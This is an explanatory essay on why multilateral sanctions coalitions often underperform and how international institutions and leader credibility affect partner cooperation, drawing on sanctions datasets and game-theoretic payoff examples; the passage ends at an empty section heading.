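# How international institutions hold multilateral sanctions coalitions together

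## Sanctions coalitions and the puzzle of their poor results

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a government uses to change another government's conduct. A government can stop exports to the other country or imports from it, freeze its assets, or withhold loans and aid. Sanctions are multilateral when several states impose them together. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have closely studied how one government persuades others to join sanctions, why they stay or leave, and whether the backing of an organization such as the United Nations (UN) helps. Governments that want to keep advanced AI chips from a rival face the same kind of problem, since no one country controls the whole supply chain.

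Definitions of sanctions overlap but differ in which disputes they cover. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues 2007), the field's most cited reference work, defines sanctions as the "deliberate, government-inspired withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal ...". "Customary" here means the trade that would probably have continued otherwise, with or without a contract. The book excludes ordinary commercial disputes, in which a government only wants a lower tariff or better market access. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) includes them, provided the sender wants the other state to change a policy. Such disputes make up nearly half of its cases, so some of the disagreement over whether coalitions work may result from which disputes researchers count.

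The embargo on Iraq illustrates the roles in a sanctions coalition. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within days the UN Security Council ordered member states to stop trading with Iraq, the *target*. The United States did most of the organizing, which made it the *leading sender*, a term that Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, uses for the state that starts a campaign and recruits others to it. Turkey and Jordan joined as *partners*. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, calls the leading sender the "primary sender" and a partner a "secondary sender".

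To secure its partners' support, the United States forgave large debts, and frontier states such as Turkey and Jordan received payments to make up for lost trade. According to Drezner, American officials were plainly worried about who would control the region's oil, but they based their case to the Security Council on violated sovereignty because its members could agree on that.

The Council's order gave this coalition *institutional backing*, a term that covers several levels of involvement. An international organization may condone sanctions that states have already chosen, call on its members to impose them, make them mandatory, or run them itself. In 1990 the Security Council made them mandatory. If the United States had recruited the same governments one by one, without a resolution, the result would have been an *ad hoc coalition*. Statistical studies tend to ignore differences in the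 level of backing. Drezner records only whether each episode had backing, so mild approval from a regional body counts the same as a binding order from the Security Council. Even by this broad standard, he finds institutional backing in only 24 episodes.

Hufbauer and colleagues describe the Iraq embargo as unprecedented in its coverage, with almost every state taking part. It still did not get Iraq out of Kuwait, which took military force. Over the following decade, the purpose shifted to stripping Iraq of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 1999 the coalition was breaking up, although they credit the sanctions with having kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his arsenal. So even the best-supported campaign on record had mixed results, and judgments of its success depend on which aim is assessed.

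### Why more partners ought to help

A target that loses one customer will look for another, and it will probably find one if it sells a good like crude oil or wheat, where one seller's product is about as good as another's. It may have to accept a small discount and ship the good farther. The sanction hurts only if it worsens the target's terms of trade, meaning the prices it gets for its exports relative to the prices it pays for its imports. Drezner notes that, according to trade theory, a sender needs more than half of the productive capacity in an interchangeable good before it can move the terms of trade. Few countries have that large a share of any good, and those that do tend not to keep it for long, but a coalition can reach it by combining its members' shares.

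Recent trade data mostly support this reasoning. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate the effect of sanctions with a gravity model, the standard tool for estimating how much two countries would normally trade. A complete embargo cuts trade between the sanctioning country and the target by about 73 percent, and a partial one by about 10 percent. On average, a complete embargo reduces this trade by about the same percentage whether the sanctioning country acts alone or with others. A target that faces twenty complete embargoes therefore loses most of its trade with twenty countries instead of one.

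However, a large coalition does not guarantee that each member gives up much trade. Since 1990, complete multilateral embargoes have reduced trade between each sanctioning state and the target less than complete unilateral embargoes have, apparently because some members' trade with the target hardly falls. The effect of the partial sanctions on Russia after its 2014 annexation of Crimea also varied among members. Syropoulos and colleagues find that these sanctions lowered Russia's trade with the sanctioning states by 21 percent on average, but the estimates for individual countries range from a clear drop for Canada to an increase for Portugal.

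The other argument for partners is legitimacy. A government under sanctions from a single rival can tell its citizens that the rival is bullying them, and they will often believe it. That claim is harder to sustain when most of the world has joined in. Allies who helped design the sanctions also have less reason to pass laws shielding their own firms from them, as Britain and France have done against American measures. Hufbauer and colleagues think legitimacy deserves more weight than it usually gets. In their view, trying to cut off a target's economy completely is often hopeless from the start, and the moral authority of a broad coalition frequently matters more than closing the last gaps.

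This seemed so obvious that scholars long treated it as a premise. Robert Gilpin wrote in 1984 that negative leverage must almost always be multilateral. Martin began her 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation* by assuming that a state's sanctions would probably fail without the cooperation of others. American governments acted on the same belief. The Clinton administration, for example, spent more than a year trying to persuade the Security Council to impose sanctions on North Korea before the United States and North Korea reached their 1994 nuclear agreement.

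### What the tests found

Most of the early statistical tests draw on the Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott dataset of foreign-policy sanctions since 1914, which grew from 103 cases in the 1985 edition to 174 in 2007.

Cooperation is scored from 1 to 4. A campaign gets a 1 if the sender acts alone, as India did against Nepal in 1989. It gets a 2 if other states offer verbal support and perhaps token restraint, roughly what the United States got after India's 1998 nuclear tests. It gets a 3 if some of the target's important trading partners impose real restrictions, though limited in time or scope, and a 4 if the important commercial nations make a major coordinated effort, as they did against Iraq.

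Hufbauer and colleagues give each episode two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and multiply them. They count a score of nine or more as a success, and about a third of all episodes reach it. The ratings depend on how researchers interpret the history, so another reader could score a good many cases differently.

Tests on these cases did not support the expectation that cooperation helps sanctions succeed. Drezner's 2000 survey counted at least four studies in which the successful episodes had the least cooperation, and none that found a significant positive link between cooperation and success. The results held in both simple comparisons and regressions with control variables, and across three measures of success. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) likewise contrasts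 policymakers' faith in coalitions with repeated findings from this dataset that unilateral sanctions work more often.

Hufbauer and colleagues, who compiled the data, also reported a negative relationship between cooperation and success at first. In their 2007 edition, which covers more cases, they found no relationship, with an average cooperation score of 2.1 for both successes and failures. An organization to which both sender and target belonged supported the sanctions in 21 percent of the successes and 22 percent of the failures.

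The pattern behind those averages varies with the sender's goal. When the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a few prisoners, successful campaigns had less cooperation on average than failed ones (1.5 against 1.9). When it wanted to weaken an adversary's military power, successful campaigns had more (2.9 against 2.4). Hufbauer and colleagues take this to mean that a leading sender needs allies for ambitious goals but can manage without them for small ones. That is plausible, but the averages come from fairly small groups of cases and don't control for other factors. In their own regressions, which do, cooperation has no significant effect.

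The cooperation scores may be inaccurate. Critics had attacked the dataset's coding, and a noisy measure would hide a real effect. Drezner checked this by comparing the scores for 110 episodes with trade figures from the International Monetary Fund.

| Cooperation with the leading sender | Episodes | Share of episodes | Target's trade with leading sender | Target's trade with all senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
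| None | 61 | 55.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 21.8% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| Modest | 15 | 13.6% | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| Significant | 10 | 9.1% | 21.1% | 56.2% |

The cooperation scores hold up rather well, since the senders' combined share of the target's trade rises from 18 percent with no cooperation to 56 percent with significant cooperation. The leading sender's own share varies fairly little, so it does not appear that states seek partners only when they lack leverage of their own. More than half of the campaigns had no partners worth counting, and only ten drew significant support. Any claim from this dataset about what large coalitions achieve therefore rests on very few episodes, and a few unusual ones could skew it.

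Partners bring more of the target's trade under sanctions. By the economic argument, this should make targets more likely to give in, but they give in no more often. If this finding is right, the United States spent half a century winning support that did not help its sanctions succeed, or made them less likely to.

Coalitions may have poor results because they form over the hardest disputes. If a leading sender seeks help mainly when the target is stubborn, coalitions will have a poor record even if every partner helps. Drezner looked for signs of this and found that cooperation was not significantly related to territorial disputes or to prior hostility between sender and target. But these are rough proxies for stubbornness, which nobody can observe directly, so his test weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

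The record may also leave out some successes, because a target that expects a large coalition to hurt it may give way at the first threat, before any sanctions are imposed. The recorded cases are then weighted towards targets that had already decided to hold out. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues make this argument in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013), and also show that the evidence was unsettled by then. Of the four representative studies of multilateral cooperation they list, two found that it helped, one found no effect and one, Drezner's, found that it hurt.

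The other main dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including 567 that never went beyond a threat. In this dataset, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time and unilateral ones 31 percent, according to Morgan and colleagues, so part of the puzzle may come from the older data.

### Two possible answers

*Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Drury 1998) reanalyzed the Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott cases with a regression method for ranked outcomes and found that cooperation reduced the chance of success only when no international organization was involved. This result is uncertain, because Hufbauer and colleagues later tested a similar combination of cooperation and organizational involvement on their enlarged dataset and found no significant effect, though they used a narrower count of organizations. Still, Drury's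 result was an early clue, and it suggested that previous studies had averaged over two different kinds of coalition, those with an international organization involved and those without.

Drezner argues that ad hoc coalitions do badly because they collapse. A coalition looks imposing when its members announce it, but then one partner openly loosens its sanctions, which he calls *backsliding*, and the others see less and less point in keeping theirs. A target that expects this has good reason to wait. In his regressions, ad hoc coalitions do worse than even a single state acting alone.

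The alternative is *dilution*, in which the coalition may stay together, but only because it asks for little or does little. Every government whose agreement the leading sender needs can insist on dropping a demand it finds awkward or exempting a product its own firms want to keep selling. Hufbauer and colleagues warn that seeking agreement can weaken the common sanctions in this way. Seeking agreement also takes time, which the target can use to find other suppliers.

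If coalitions collapse, the evidence should appear some time after sanctions begin, as partners change their policies and trade resumes, whereas dilution would be visible from the first day in the text of the members' agreement. An organization that penalizes partners for leaving and reassures each one that the others are staying would address collapse. It would not necessarily reduce dilution, and could make it worse if involving the organization means more governments must approve the wording.

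## Why partners are tempted to keep trading

Coalitions begin to collapse or water down their demands because of the trade their members give up. When a government joins an embargo, its exporters lose their sales to the target, and some of those sales go to exporters in countries that are still trading. A partner's temptation to leave is the difference between what it would get by trading while the others sanction and what it gets by sanctioning with them. If it leaves, it recovers its old sales and gains new ones at better prices because its competitors have gone, but it also weakens the embargo, which harms its own foreign policy.

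### Two suppliers and one target

*Reputation or interaction* (Walentek 2022) models two potential senders of sanctions as if they were firms in Cournot competition. Both sell the same product, such as computer processors, to the target at the same cost. Each decides how much to ship, and the price depends on the total.

In an example with invented numbers, two states sell the same product to the target. The price is 100 minus the total quantity shipped, and each unit costs 10 to make. If one state ships q units, the other earns the most by shipping (90 − q)/2. When both do this, each ships 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 30 × 30 = 900. If one state stops trading, the other ships 45 units at a price of 55 and earns 45 × 45 = 2,025. The target then gets a quarter less of the product and pays more per unit, so even one state's sanctions do it some harm.

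On profits alone, neither state would want a joint embargo, which would leave both with nothing. Walentek turns the situation into a prisoner's dilemma by replacing the profits with a general benefit and cost of cooperating. He presents this as a simplification, but it also adds something, namely a benefit from the embargo itself. So let each state value a full embargo at 1,500, and a half embargo, in which only one of them sanctions, at 300. Adding profits to these values gives a state's payoff for each round, say a year:

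| | Other state sanctions | Other state trades |
|---|---|---|
| State sanctions | 1,500 | 300 |
| State trades | 2,325 | 900 |

Both states prefer the joint embargo to open trade, yet each does better by trading, whatever the other does. A state receives 1,500 under the joint embargo and 2,325 if it alone trades, so it gains 825 by leaving. It gives up 1,200 in embargo value and earns 2,025 in profit, of which 900 comes from its ordinary trade and 1,125 is extra profit it makes because the other state has withdrawn. Without that extra profit, a state trading alone would receive only 1,200 in total, and neither state would leave. In this market, then, the coalition itself creates the temptation to leave, because it removes the defector's competition.

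The prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on the assumption that a full embargo is worth far more than half of one. Walentek's earlier conference paper, *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, lists a benefit from joint action as one of the dilemma's four assumptions. The others are that sanctions cost the sender something, that agreements are hard to enforce, and that a state gains by defecting. Given the mixed record of coalitions, the benefit from joint action is the weakest of the four. If a second sender added nothing, a full embargo would also be worth only 300, and both states would be better off trading. Leaders might still want partners because voters like to see their country act with others, but Walentek's tests of both explanations favoured the view that governments cooperate to make sanctions work.

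### Three routes to joint sanctions

Not every coalition faces a prisoner's dilemma. Martin separates three situations, which Walentek summarises as coincidence, coadjustment and coercion.

In *coincidence*, both states want sanctions anyway, perhaps because the target is weak or because they are ideological allies, as senders often were during the Cold War. In the invented market, both states would have to feel much more strongly about the target, for example by valuing a full embargo at 3,500 and a half embargo at 1,000. A state that left the joint embargo would then get 3,025 instead of 3,500, and a state sanctioning alone would get 1,000, compared with 900 under open trade. An institution has no cheating to prevent here, but it can still help the two governments agree on a starting date and a list of banned goods. Martin argues in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that multilateral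 arrangements can work well for coordination problems, in which states mainly need to settle on the same course.

*Coadjustment* is the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where each state is willing to sanction only if the other does. Martin expects institutions to help here. They could expose cheating sooner or penalize a state for leaving. Any penalty above 825 would keep a partner in, even if the two states never dealt with each other again. But in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* she argues that multilateralism is a poor solution to collaboration problems, the class that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The two claims are compatible if the help comes from monitoring and penalties, which a forum where governments only meet and vote may not provide.

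In *coercion*, one state has to pressure the other to join. Suppose the leading sender has the stronger feelings (3,500 and 1,000) and its partner has the original ones (1,500 and 300). The partner gets 2,325 if it trades while the leader sanctions, and 1,500 if it joins. The leader's determination weakens its leverage. It cannot keep the partner in the coalition by threatening to resume trade, because the partner knows the leader would rather sanction alone than not at all.

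The leader therefore has to offer or threaten something on another matter. Political scientists call this *issue linkage*. The leader might pay the partner compensation (a *side payment*) or threaten to cut its aid. In the example, the reward or penalty must be worth at least 825 a year to the partner. The leader gains 2,500 a year from the partner's cooperation, so it can afford to pay. But the partner must also believe that the leader will keep its word, and an institution can help by making it more embarrassing to break a promise.

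Martin argues in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that multilateral sanctions frequently come about when one state uses persuasion, threats and promises to bring in the rest. She notes that the record may exaggerate how typical this is. If no state is willing to lead, each may wait for another to act, and sanctions that would have benefited all of them never happen. Datasets omit these failures because there is no case to record, so coadjustment problems could be more common than the data suggest.

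### How far ahead a partner must look

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both states trade. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, though, and a state that cheats this year may pay for it later. Suppose both states sanction until one of them trades, after which both trade for good. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. Let w be the weight a state puts on a payoff one round from now, compared with the same payoff today. A state that stays in gets 1,500 every round. One that leaves gets 2,325 once and 900 in every later round. Staying is at least as good if

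1,500 / (1 − w) ≥ 2,325 + 900w / (1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

w ≥ (2,325 − 1,500) / (2,325 − 900) = 825 / 1,425 ≈ 0.58

The numerator is the temptation to leave, and the denominator is the drop in the defector's payoff once the other state retaliates. Walentek's model has the same rule in simpler notation. Cooperation can last if the probability that the two states meet again is at least c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit.

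A government that discounts the future by 10 percent a year gives next year's payoffs a weight of about 0.9, well above the 0.58 threshold. That weight applies only if the other state notices cheating and responds within a year. If the response takes five years, the weight is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, which is barely enough. At six years it is 0.53, and the partner does better by cheating. Doubts about the leading sender also lower the weight. If the partner sees a 40 percent chance each year that the leader will abandon the campaign, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.54, even if cheating would draw a response within a year. Institutions can raise these weights through monitoring and by making commitments harder to drop.

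The example also treats sanctions as all or nothing. In practice, a sanctioning state's firms can often still trade with the target through third countries, at a higher cost. Walentek discusses this case in a note. The table below applies it to the invented market, with one state sanctioning and the other trading freely. Stricter enforcement raises the added cost for the sanctioning state's firms.

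| Added cost per unit | Price in the target | Profit of the sanctioning state's firms | Profit of the other state's firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 15 | 45 | 400 | 1,225 |
| 30 | 50 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 0 | 2,025 |

Walentek points out that the more strictly one sender polices its own firms, the more the other earns by trading. This is awkward for a leading sender, because in this market much of what its firms give up goes to any partner that stays out. Martin, however, argues that costly sanctions help a leader win cooperation by showing that it is committed. Both effects could operate at once, and the model cannot determine which is larger.

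A partner can also loosen its enforcement gradually. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of two books on the subject, gives the example of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. Members could relax their enforcement without leaving the organization. Such cheating is harder to spot than an open exit, and the other members may not think a small lapse justifies ending the embargo.

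The review also argues that an institution's usefulness depends on its members' domestic politics, which the model leaves out. The 2,325 that a government gets from being the only partner to trade combines its exporters' profits with a foreign-policy benefit to the government itself. A government that counted those profits at half their value would get about 1,313 from trading alone, so it would stay in the embargo, where it gets 1,500. Where exporters have more influence, the same market could strongly tempt the government to leave.

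### Agreeing on the terms

So far the two states have only had to choose between sanctioning and trading. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thinks that sorting international problems into simple games of this kind is misleading, and he cites Martin's work as one application of the approach. Governments nearly always have many possible agreements to choose from, and they disagree about which is best. They therefore face a *bargaining* problem first, over which agreement to adopt, and then an *enforcement* problem, keeping everyone to it. Even states that all want sanctions can disagree about which goods to ban, whether to honour existing contracts and who should be compensated.

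In Fearon's model, two states prefer either of two possible deals to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and go without the benefits of cooperating until then. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a grim trigger, in which cheating goes unnoticed for a time. A deal is easier to enforce when the states care more about the future, detect cheating faster, gain less from cheating and lose more if cooperation ends. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one. In the invented market, suppose an exemption makes the joint embargo worth 1,700 to one state and 1,300 to the other. The weight that the state with the worse deal must put on the future to stay in rises from 0.58 to 0.72.

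Caring about the future makes the bargaining harder, though. The better deal is worth 400 more than the worse one every round, which adds up to 2,000 over the life of the agreement for a state with a weight of 0.8 and 8,000 for a state with a weight of 0.95. A state that refuses the worse deal for another round gives up only 400 (1,300 less 900), however patient it is, so patient states have more reason to hold out. In one of Fearon's illustrations, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year and wait a year on average for an agreement, in the slowest outcome the model allows. By his formula, they would wait two years if they discounted by 5 percent.

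An institution that makes a coalition more durable also gives its members more reason to fight over the terms, which can delay or weaken the sanctions. Fearon expects members to fight less when they will cooperate only briefly. By that logic, governments should agree faster on an emergency embargo than on export controls they expect to keep for decades.

This result is less secure than the one about enforcement because it comes from a model with only two possible deals, while real governments can usually settle on something in between. In standard models where governments can compromise and know each other's aims, they agree at once. They may still delay when they are unsure of each other's aims, since a partner may exaggerate its losses to win an exemption. Fearon concludes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for such cases.

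Fearon also explains why cheating may seem less of a worry than it is. Governments that expect a deal to collapse have little reason to negotiate seriously, so they may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague for political reasons. Researchers can therefore study serious negotiations mostly in cases where governments already thought enforcement was manageable. Fearon cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, who found little evidence that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Backsliding could likewise be the greater obstacle to sanctions even if the record is full of arguments over exemptions, because fear of it may have stopped other coalitions from forming.

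## How a leading sender makes its commitment believable

A government that joins a sanctions campaign must guess what the leading sender will do later. The leader may lift its own sanctions after an election, leaving the partner with lost sales and no benefit from them. It may also fail to pay the compensation it promised, or never carry out its threats. Martin's explanation of how coalitions form is largely about how a leader overcomes these doubts.

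### Threats and promises

Other states can free ride on the leader's sanctions by continuing to trade with the target, so in Martin's account the leader uses issue linkage, tying their cooperation on sanctions to other issues. This works only if they believe the leader will follow through, and a leader often has good reason not to. In 1982 the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them sanction the Soviet Union. At the time, American firms were lobbying against the sanctions already in place and some members of Congress wanted to end them, which Martin takes as a sign that Congress would not have backed a trade war.

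In the invented market, a partner that keeps trading while a determined leader sanctions gets 2,325 a year, and it gets 1,500 if it joins. Suppose the leader threatens to cut off aid worth 1,000 a year to the partner, and that doing so would lose the leader influence worth 400. If the partner believes the threat, it expects only 1,325 from trading, so it joins. But if the partner keeps trading anyway, the leader would lose 400 by cutting the aid and nothing by continuing it, so it continues the aid. The partner can work this out in advance, so it keeps trading. Now suppose that backing down would lose the leader standing worth 500. The leader would then lose less by carrying out the threat, so the partner joins and the leader never has to cut the aid. In Martin's own game, too, leaders don't end up carrying out threats, though she notes that they sometimes would if the two states were unsure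 of each other's aims.

She adds that side payments lead to similar results, though the sums differ. A leader that promises 1,000 has to pay it only if the promise works and the partner joins. Breaking the promise would then save the leader 1,000, so a loss of standing worth 500 isn't enough to make it pay. Even the smallest useful payment, a little over 825, requires a bigger penalty for breaking the promise than the threat does. Paying in instalments helps, because the leader then never owes the partner much at once.

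Martin's solution is for the leader to raise its *audience costs*, the political damage a government suffers, at home or abroad, when it goes back on a public commitment. She credits the concept to a 1990 conference paper by Fearon on deterrence. A leader can raise these costs by choosing sanctions that hurt its own economy, or by making its commitment through an international institution. Reneging would then be embarrassing, so partners have reason to think the leader will keep its word. Martin (1992) calls these the central factors in the credibility of sanctions.

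The argument is missing a step, because the audience costs attach to the sanctions while the threat or promise concerns something else, such as aid. The likely connection is that a leader with a lot to lose if the campaign fails for lack of partners will go further to keep them. This matters most when the two governments want different things. Martin accepts that talk alone may be enough when their interests are closer.

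### Which costs bind the leader

Not all the costs of sanctions make a leader more likely to keep its word. When a government cancels a contract and pays the penalty, it can show partners that it cares about the dispute, since an indifferent government wouldn't have paid. But the penalty is a *sunk cost*. The money is gone whatever the government does next, so having paid it doesn't make giving up later any harder.

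A leader may also overestimate how much its sacrifices impress other governments. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* reports three controlled experiments on deterrence. Participants randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not give way as the senders expected. Coalition partners may respond better because they are not opponents.

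Most of the cost of sanctions recurs, because exporters lose sales every year until the sanctions end. A leader that keeps sanctions in place despite this cost shows that it still cares, but it always has a reason to lift them, and a target may count on it doing so. In Drezner's regressions, targets conceded significantly less when sanctions cost the leading sender a larger share of its national income. That could also be because leaders accept higher costs in harder disputes.

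Martin's argument therefore depends on the audience costs that a leader incurs only if it backs down. Her data measure these indirectly, by recording how much the sanctions cost the leader. She assumes that a leader would face higher audience costs for abandoning a more expensive strategy.

At home, that assumption could easily fail, because the exporters who bear the cost of sanctions are glad to see them end. Ronald Reagan campaigned on a pledge to lift the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union, and lifted it three months after taking office. Voters in general may feel differently. Walentek cites research by Whang that found sanctions raised the approval ratings of American presidents between 1948 and 1999, whether or not the sanctions worked. But this does not mean that dropping sanctions would lower a president's approval.

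An institution adds a foreign audience, because a leader that asks other governments to vote for sanctions and then abandons the sanctions loses standing with those governments, which it needs for other business. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* points out that an international commitment can also help a government at home, by convincing exporters that the government is no longer free to give them what they want.

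Neither effect helps much if the leader can easily rewrite the commitment. The review warns that member states, or interest groups within them, can capture an institution. Every COCOM member could in principle veto changes to the list of controlled goods, but according to Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, the United States held the veto in practice. A promise made through COCOM therefore probably bound the United States less than one made through a body it did not dominate.

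### The evidence from 99 cases

Martin tested her argument on 99 sanctions episodes since 1945, using the Hufbauer-Schott-Elliott data and some variables of her own. She wanted to explain cooperation, so she left out the dataset's success ratings, and her results don't show whether a credible leader is more likely to get its way with the target. She measured cooperation on a four-level scale and by the number of countries taking part. Her main explanatory variables were the cost of the sanctions to the leading sender and the involvement of an international institution.

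Costly sanctions and institutional involvement were both associated with high levels of cooperation. Walentek describes the association with institutional involvement as her main finding. But her predictions of how many countries will join are very imprecise. For every combination of cost and institutional involvement she presents, the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to one country, the leader acting alone. Martin offers the predicted numbers only as illustrations and puts more weight on the coefficients behind them.

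King (1989), in *Event Count Models for International Relations*, gives a sense of how much the sender's cost might affect the number of countries that impose sanctions. He used data that Martin, Hufbauer and Schott had collected on 75 episodes since the First World War, a different sample from Martin's 99. Cost is scored from 1 (a net gain for the sender) to 4 (a major loss). In his models, which also control for the target's stability, each extra point of cost multiplies the expected number of sanctioning countries by a fixed factor.

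King estimated three versions of the model. The first uses the data without adjustment. The dataset leaves out disputes in which nobody imposed sanctions, which makes the effects look smaller than they are, so the second version corrects for this. The third also allows the strength of one country's influence on others' decisions to differ when the United States leads. The multipliers and intervals below are calculated from King's coefficients and standard errors.

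| Model | Coefficient on cost | Standard error | Multiplier per point of cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.510 | 0.108 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Corrected for missing disputes | 1.265 | 0.619 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.9 |
| Corrected, with separate American effect | 1.417 | 0.517 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11.4 |

The average episode in this sample had 3.4 sanctioning countries. King estimates that one more point of cost adds about 1.5 countries in the simple model and 4.3 in the corrected one. The correction makes the estimate much larger but much less certain, with an interval that runs from almost no effect to a twelvefold increase. Higher costs seem to go with more partners, but the data are too imprecise to show how many more.

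Two of King's choices also limit what we can conclude from the figures. He dropped three episodes, mainly British-led, in which a large share of the world's countries took part, so the results may not apply to the biggest coalitions. He also had no variable for institutions. If leaders that accept heavy costs also tend to seek institutional backing, some of the apparent effect of cost may come from that backing.

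Martin and King both find signs of a bandwagon effect, in which each country that joins makes others more likely to follow. If countries decided independently, the number of participants in episodes with the same cost and target stability would have a variance about equal to its mean. King estimates that the variance is 2.8 times the mean in the simple model and 5.6 times in the corrected one. The effect is weaker in American-led campaigns, and he attributes this to the United States often acting before it has its allies' support.

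A bandwagon would make the first few partners especially valuable to a leader, though Drezner points out that one departure can also prompt others. But high variance is ambiguous evidence of a bandwagon, because it would also appear if episodes differed in ways the model leaves out, for example if some targets were more widely disliked than others. King himself warns, about simpler models of this kind, that quite different processes can produce the same pattern of counts.

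### Other reasons why cost and cooperation might go together

A leader may accept heavy losses because a dispute is serious, and its partners may join for the same reason. Cost and cooperation would then rise together even if the leader's losses did nothing to persuade its partners. Some evidence counts against this explanation. According to Drezner, Martin's tests in *Coercive Cooperation* found no link between cooperation and either the size of the demand or the expectation of future conflict. Martin also describes leaders using threats and side payments to build coalitions, which they wouldn't need if their partners cared as much as they did. But the size of the demand is a crude measure of how much a dispute matters to third countries, so the seriousness of the dispute may still explain part of the link between cost and cooperation.

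King notes that, on Hufbauer and Schott's analysis, a sender facing high costs has more reason to look for help. If so, partners join because the leader tries harder to recruit them, and they may not find its commitment any more believable than before. A correlation between cost and the number of partners fits this explanation as well as Martin's. Distinguishing the two requires case histories that show whether partners doubted the leader until it accepted losses of its own.

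Drezner found no clear link between cost and cooperation, which raises a more basic doubt. In his regression on 115 episodes, the coefficient on the leading sender's cost was slightly negative and far from significant (−0.288, t = −0.77). His data start in 1914, and he measured cost as a share of the sender's national income, whereas King used the four-level score. The difference could matter, because an embargo that ruins a few American industries may barely change national income, yet partners would certainly notice it. Even so, a finding that depends on how researchers measure cost is weaker than Martin's abstract suggests, and Drezner's regression at least controls for several features of the dispute.

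The role of institutions is open to a similar challenge. Martin assumes that an institution gives its backing before governments decide whether to cooperate, but Drezner disputes this order. He argues that a leading sender has to lobby foreign governments, as well as their representatives in the organization, to win the organization's support. A government that has already decided to impose sanctions will probably vote for a resolution calling for them, so the institution's backing may partly reflect cooperation the leading sender has already secured.

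Cooperation and institutional backing may also both result from the kind of dispute. Drezner ran a separate regression for each, and outside help for the target was the only factor significant in both. Perhaps leading senders work harder to recruit both partners and organizations when a rival power is supporting the target, though the help could equally be a response to a large coalition.

Martin's book examines four sets of cases, including the Falklands conflict, as well as statistics. A dated record of each government's commitments can show whether an institution acted before its members did. Which came first matters less for keeping partners than for recruiting them. A government that decided on sanctions before the vote still makes a public commitment by voting for them, which makes leaving the coalition more awkward.

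Martin also thought her results contradicted hegemonic stability theory, which holds that cooperation depends on a dominant state to organize it. A dominant state can threaten and offer the most, yet in her results such states attracted less cooperation than smaller ones. That makes sense if partners' doubts are the main obstacle, because greater resources don't make a promise more believable.

*International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* interprets the same results differently. It argues that dominant states draw less cooperation but also succeed more often, which is compatible with the theory. Hufbauer and colleagues found that American sanctions worked far better before 1973, around when many analysts say American dominance ended. By the review's account, the United States may have had few partners in those years because it needed few. Martin's data can't settle this because they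 measure how many states joined a campaign, not how hard the leader tried to recruit them.

### A leader's record

If partners respond to credibility, a leader's past conduct should matter as well as the costs it accepts in the current dispute. Walentek models this as *indirect reciprocity*, in which a state cooperates with states that have cooperated with others. Cooperation can then last even if the same two states never meet again, as long as the chance that a state knows the other's record is at least c/b, the same threshold as in his model of repeated dealings.

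He tested the idea on the TIES data. The published version covers 1,325 threatened or imposed sanctions with a clear leading sender, 285 of them multilateral. It scores a leader's reputation by averaging how committed it was in up to five previous episodes, on a scale from weak to high. It measures repeated dealings by the number of years the leader had belonged to the organization coordinating the sanctions. Because the data identify that organization in only some cases, it also uses the leader's total number of memberships and the years spent in all of them.

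Leaders with a record of moderate or high commitment were more likely to have partners, and years in institutions made little difference to their chances. Leaders with a weak record were more likely to have a coalition the more years they had spent in institutions. At around the median number of years in the coordinating organization, their chances were about as good as those of leaders with better records. Institutions appear to substitute for a good reputation when a leader lacks one. In a 2019 draft, Walentek reported years in the coordinating organization as a key predictor in its own right, but in the published version that effect is not significant for leaders as a whole.

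This supports Martin's general claim that partners pay attention to whether a leader will stick with a campaign. It does not test her specific mechanism, because the study leaves out what the current sanctions cost the leader, and long membership in an organization does not mean that the organization backs a particular campaign. The controls also leave out the year. Memberships lengthen over time and multilateral sanctions have become more common, so a shared trend could explain part of the link between them.

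The control variables also bear on the earlier objections. In the larger samples, coalitions were more likely when the dispute concerned security, as one would expect if partners join partly because the issue matters to them. They were less likely when the United States was involved, in line with Martin's results. On this evidence, a government that often drops sanctions has the most to gain from working through an institution, while one with a record of maintaining them can often find partners without one.

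## What the backing of an institution adds

Years of membership in international organizations are a poor measure of what an organization does for a particular sanctions campaign. It may only pass a supportive resolution, or it may send inspectors to the target's borders, and there is no reason to expect the same results from both.

### Grades of backing

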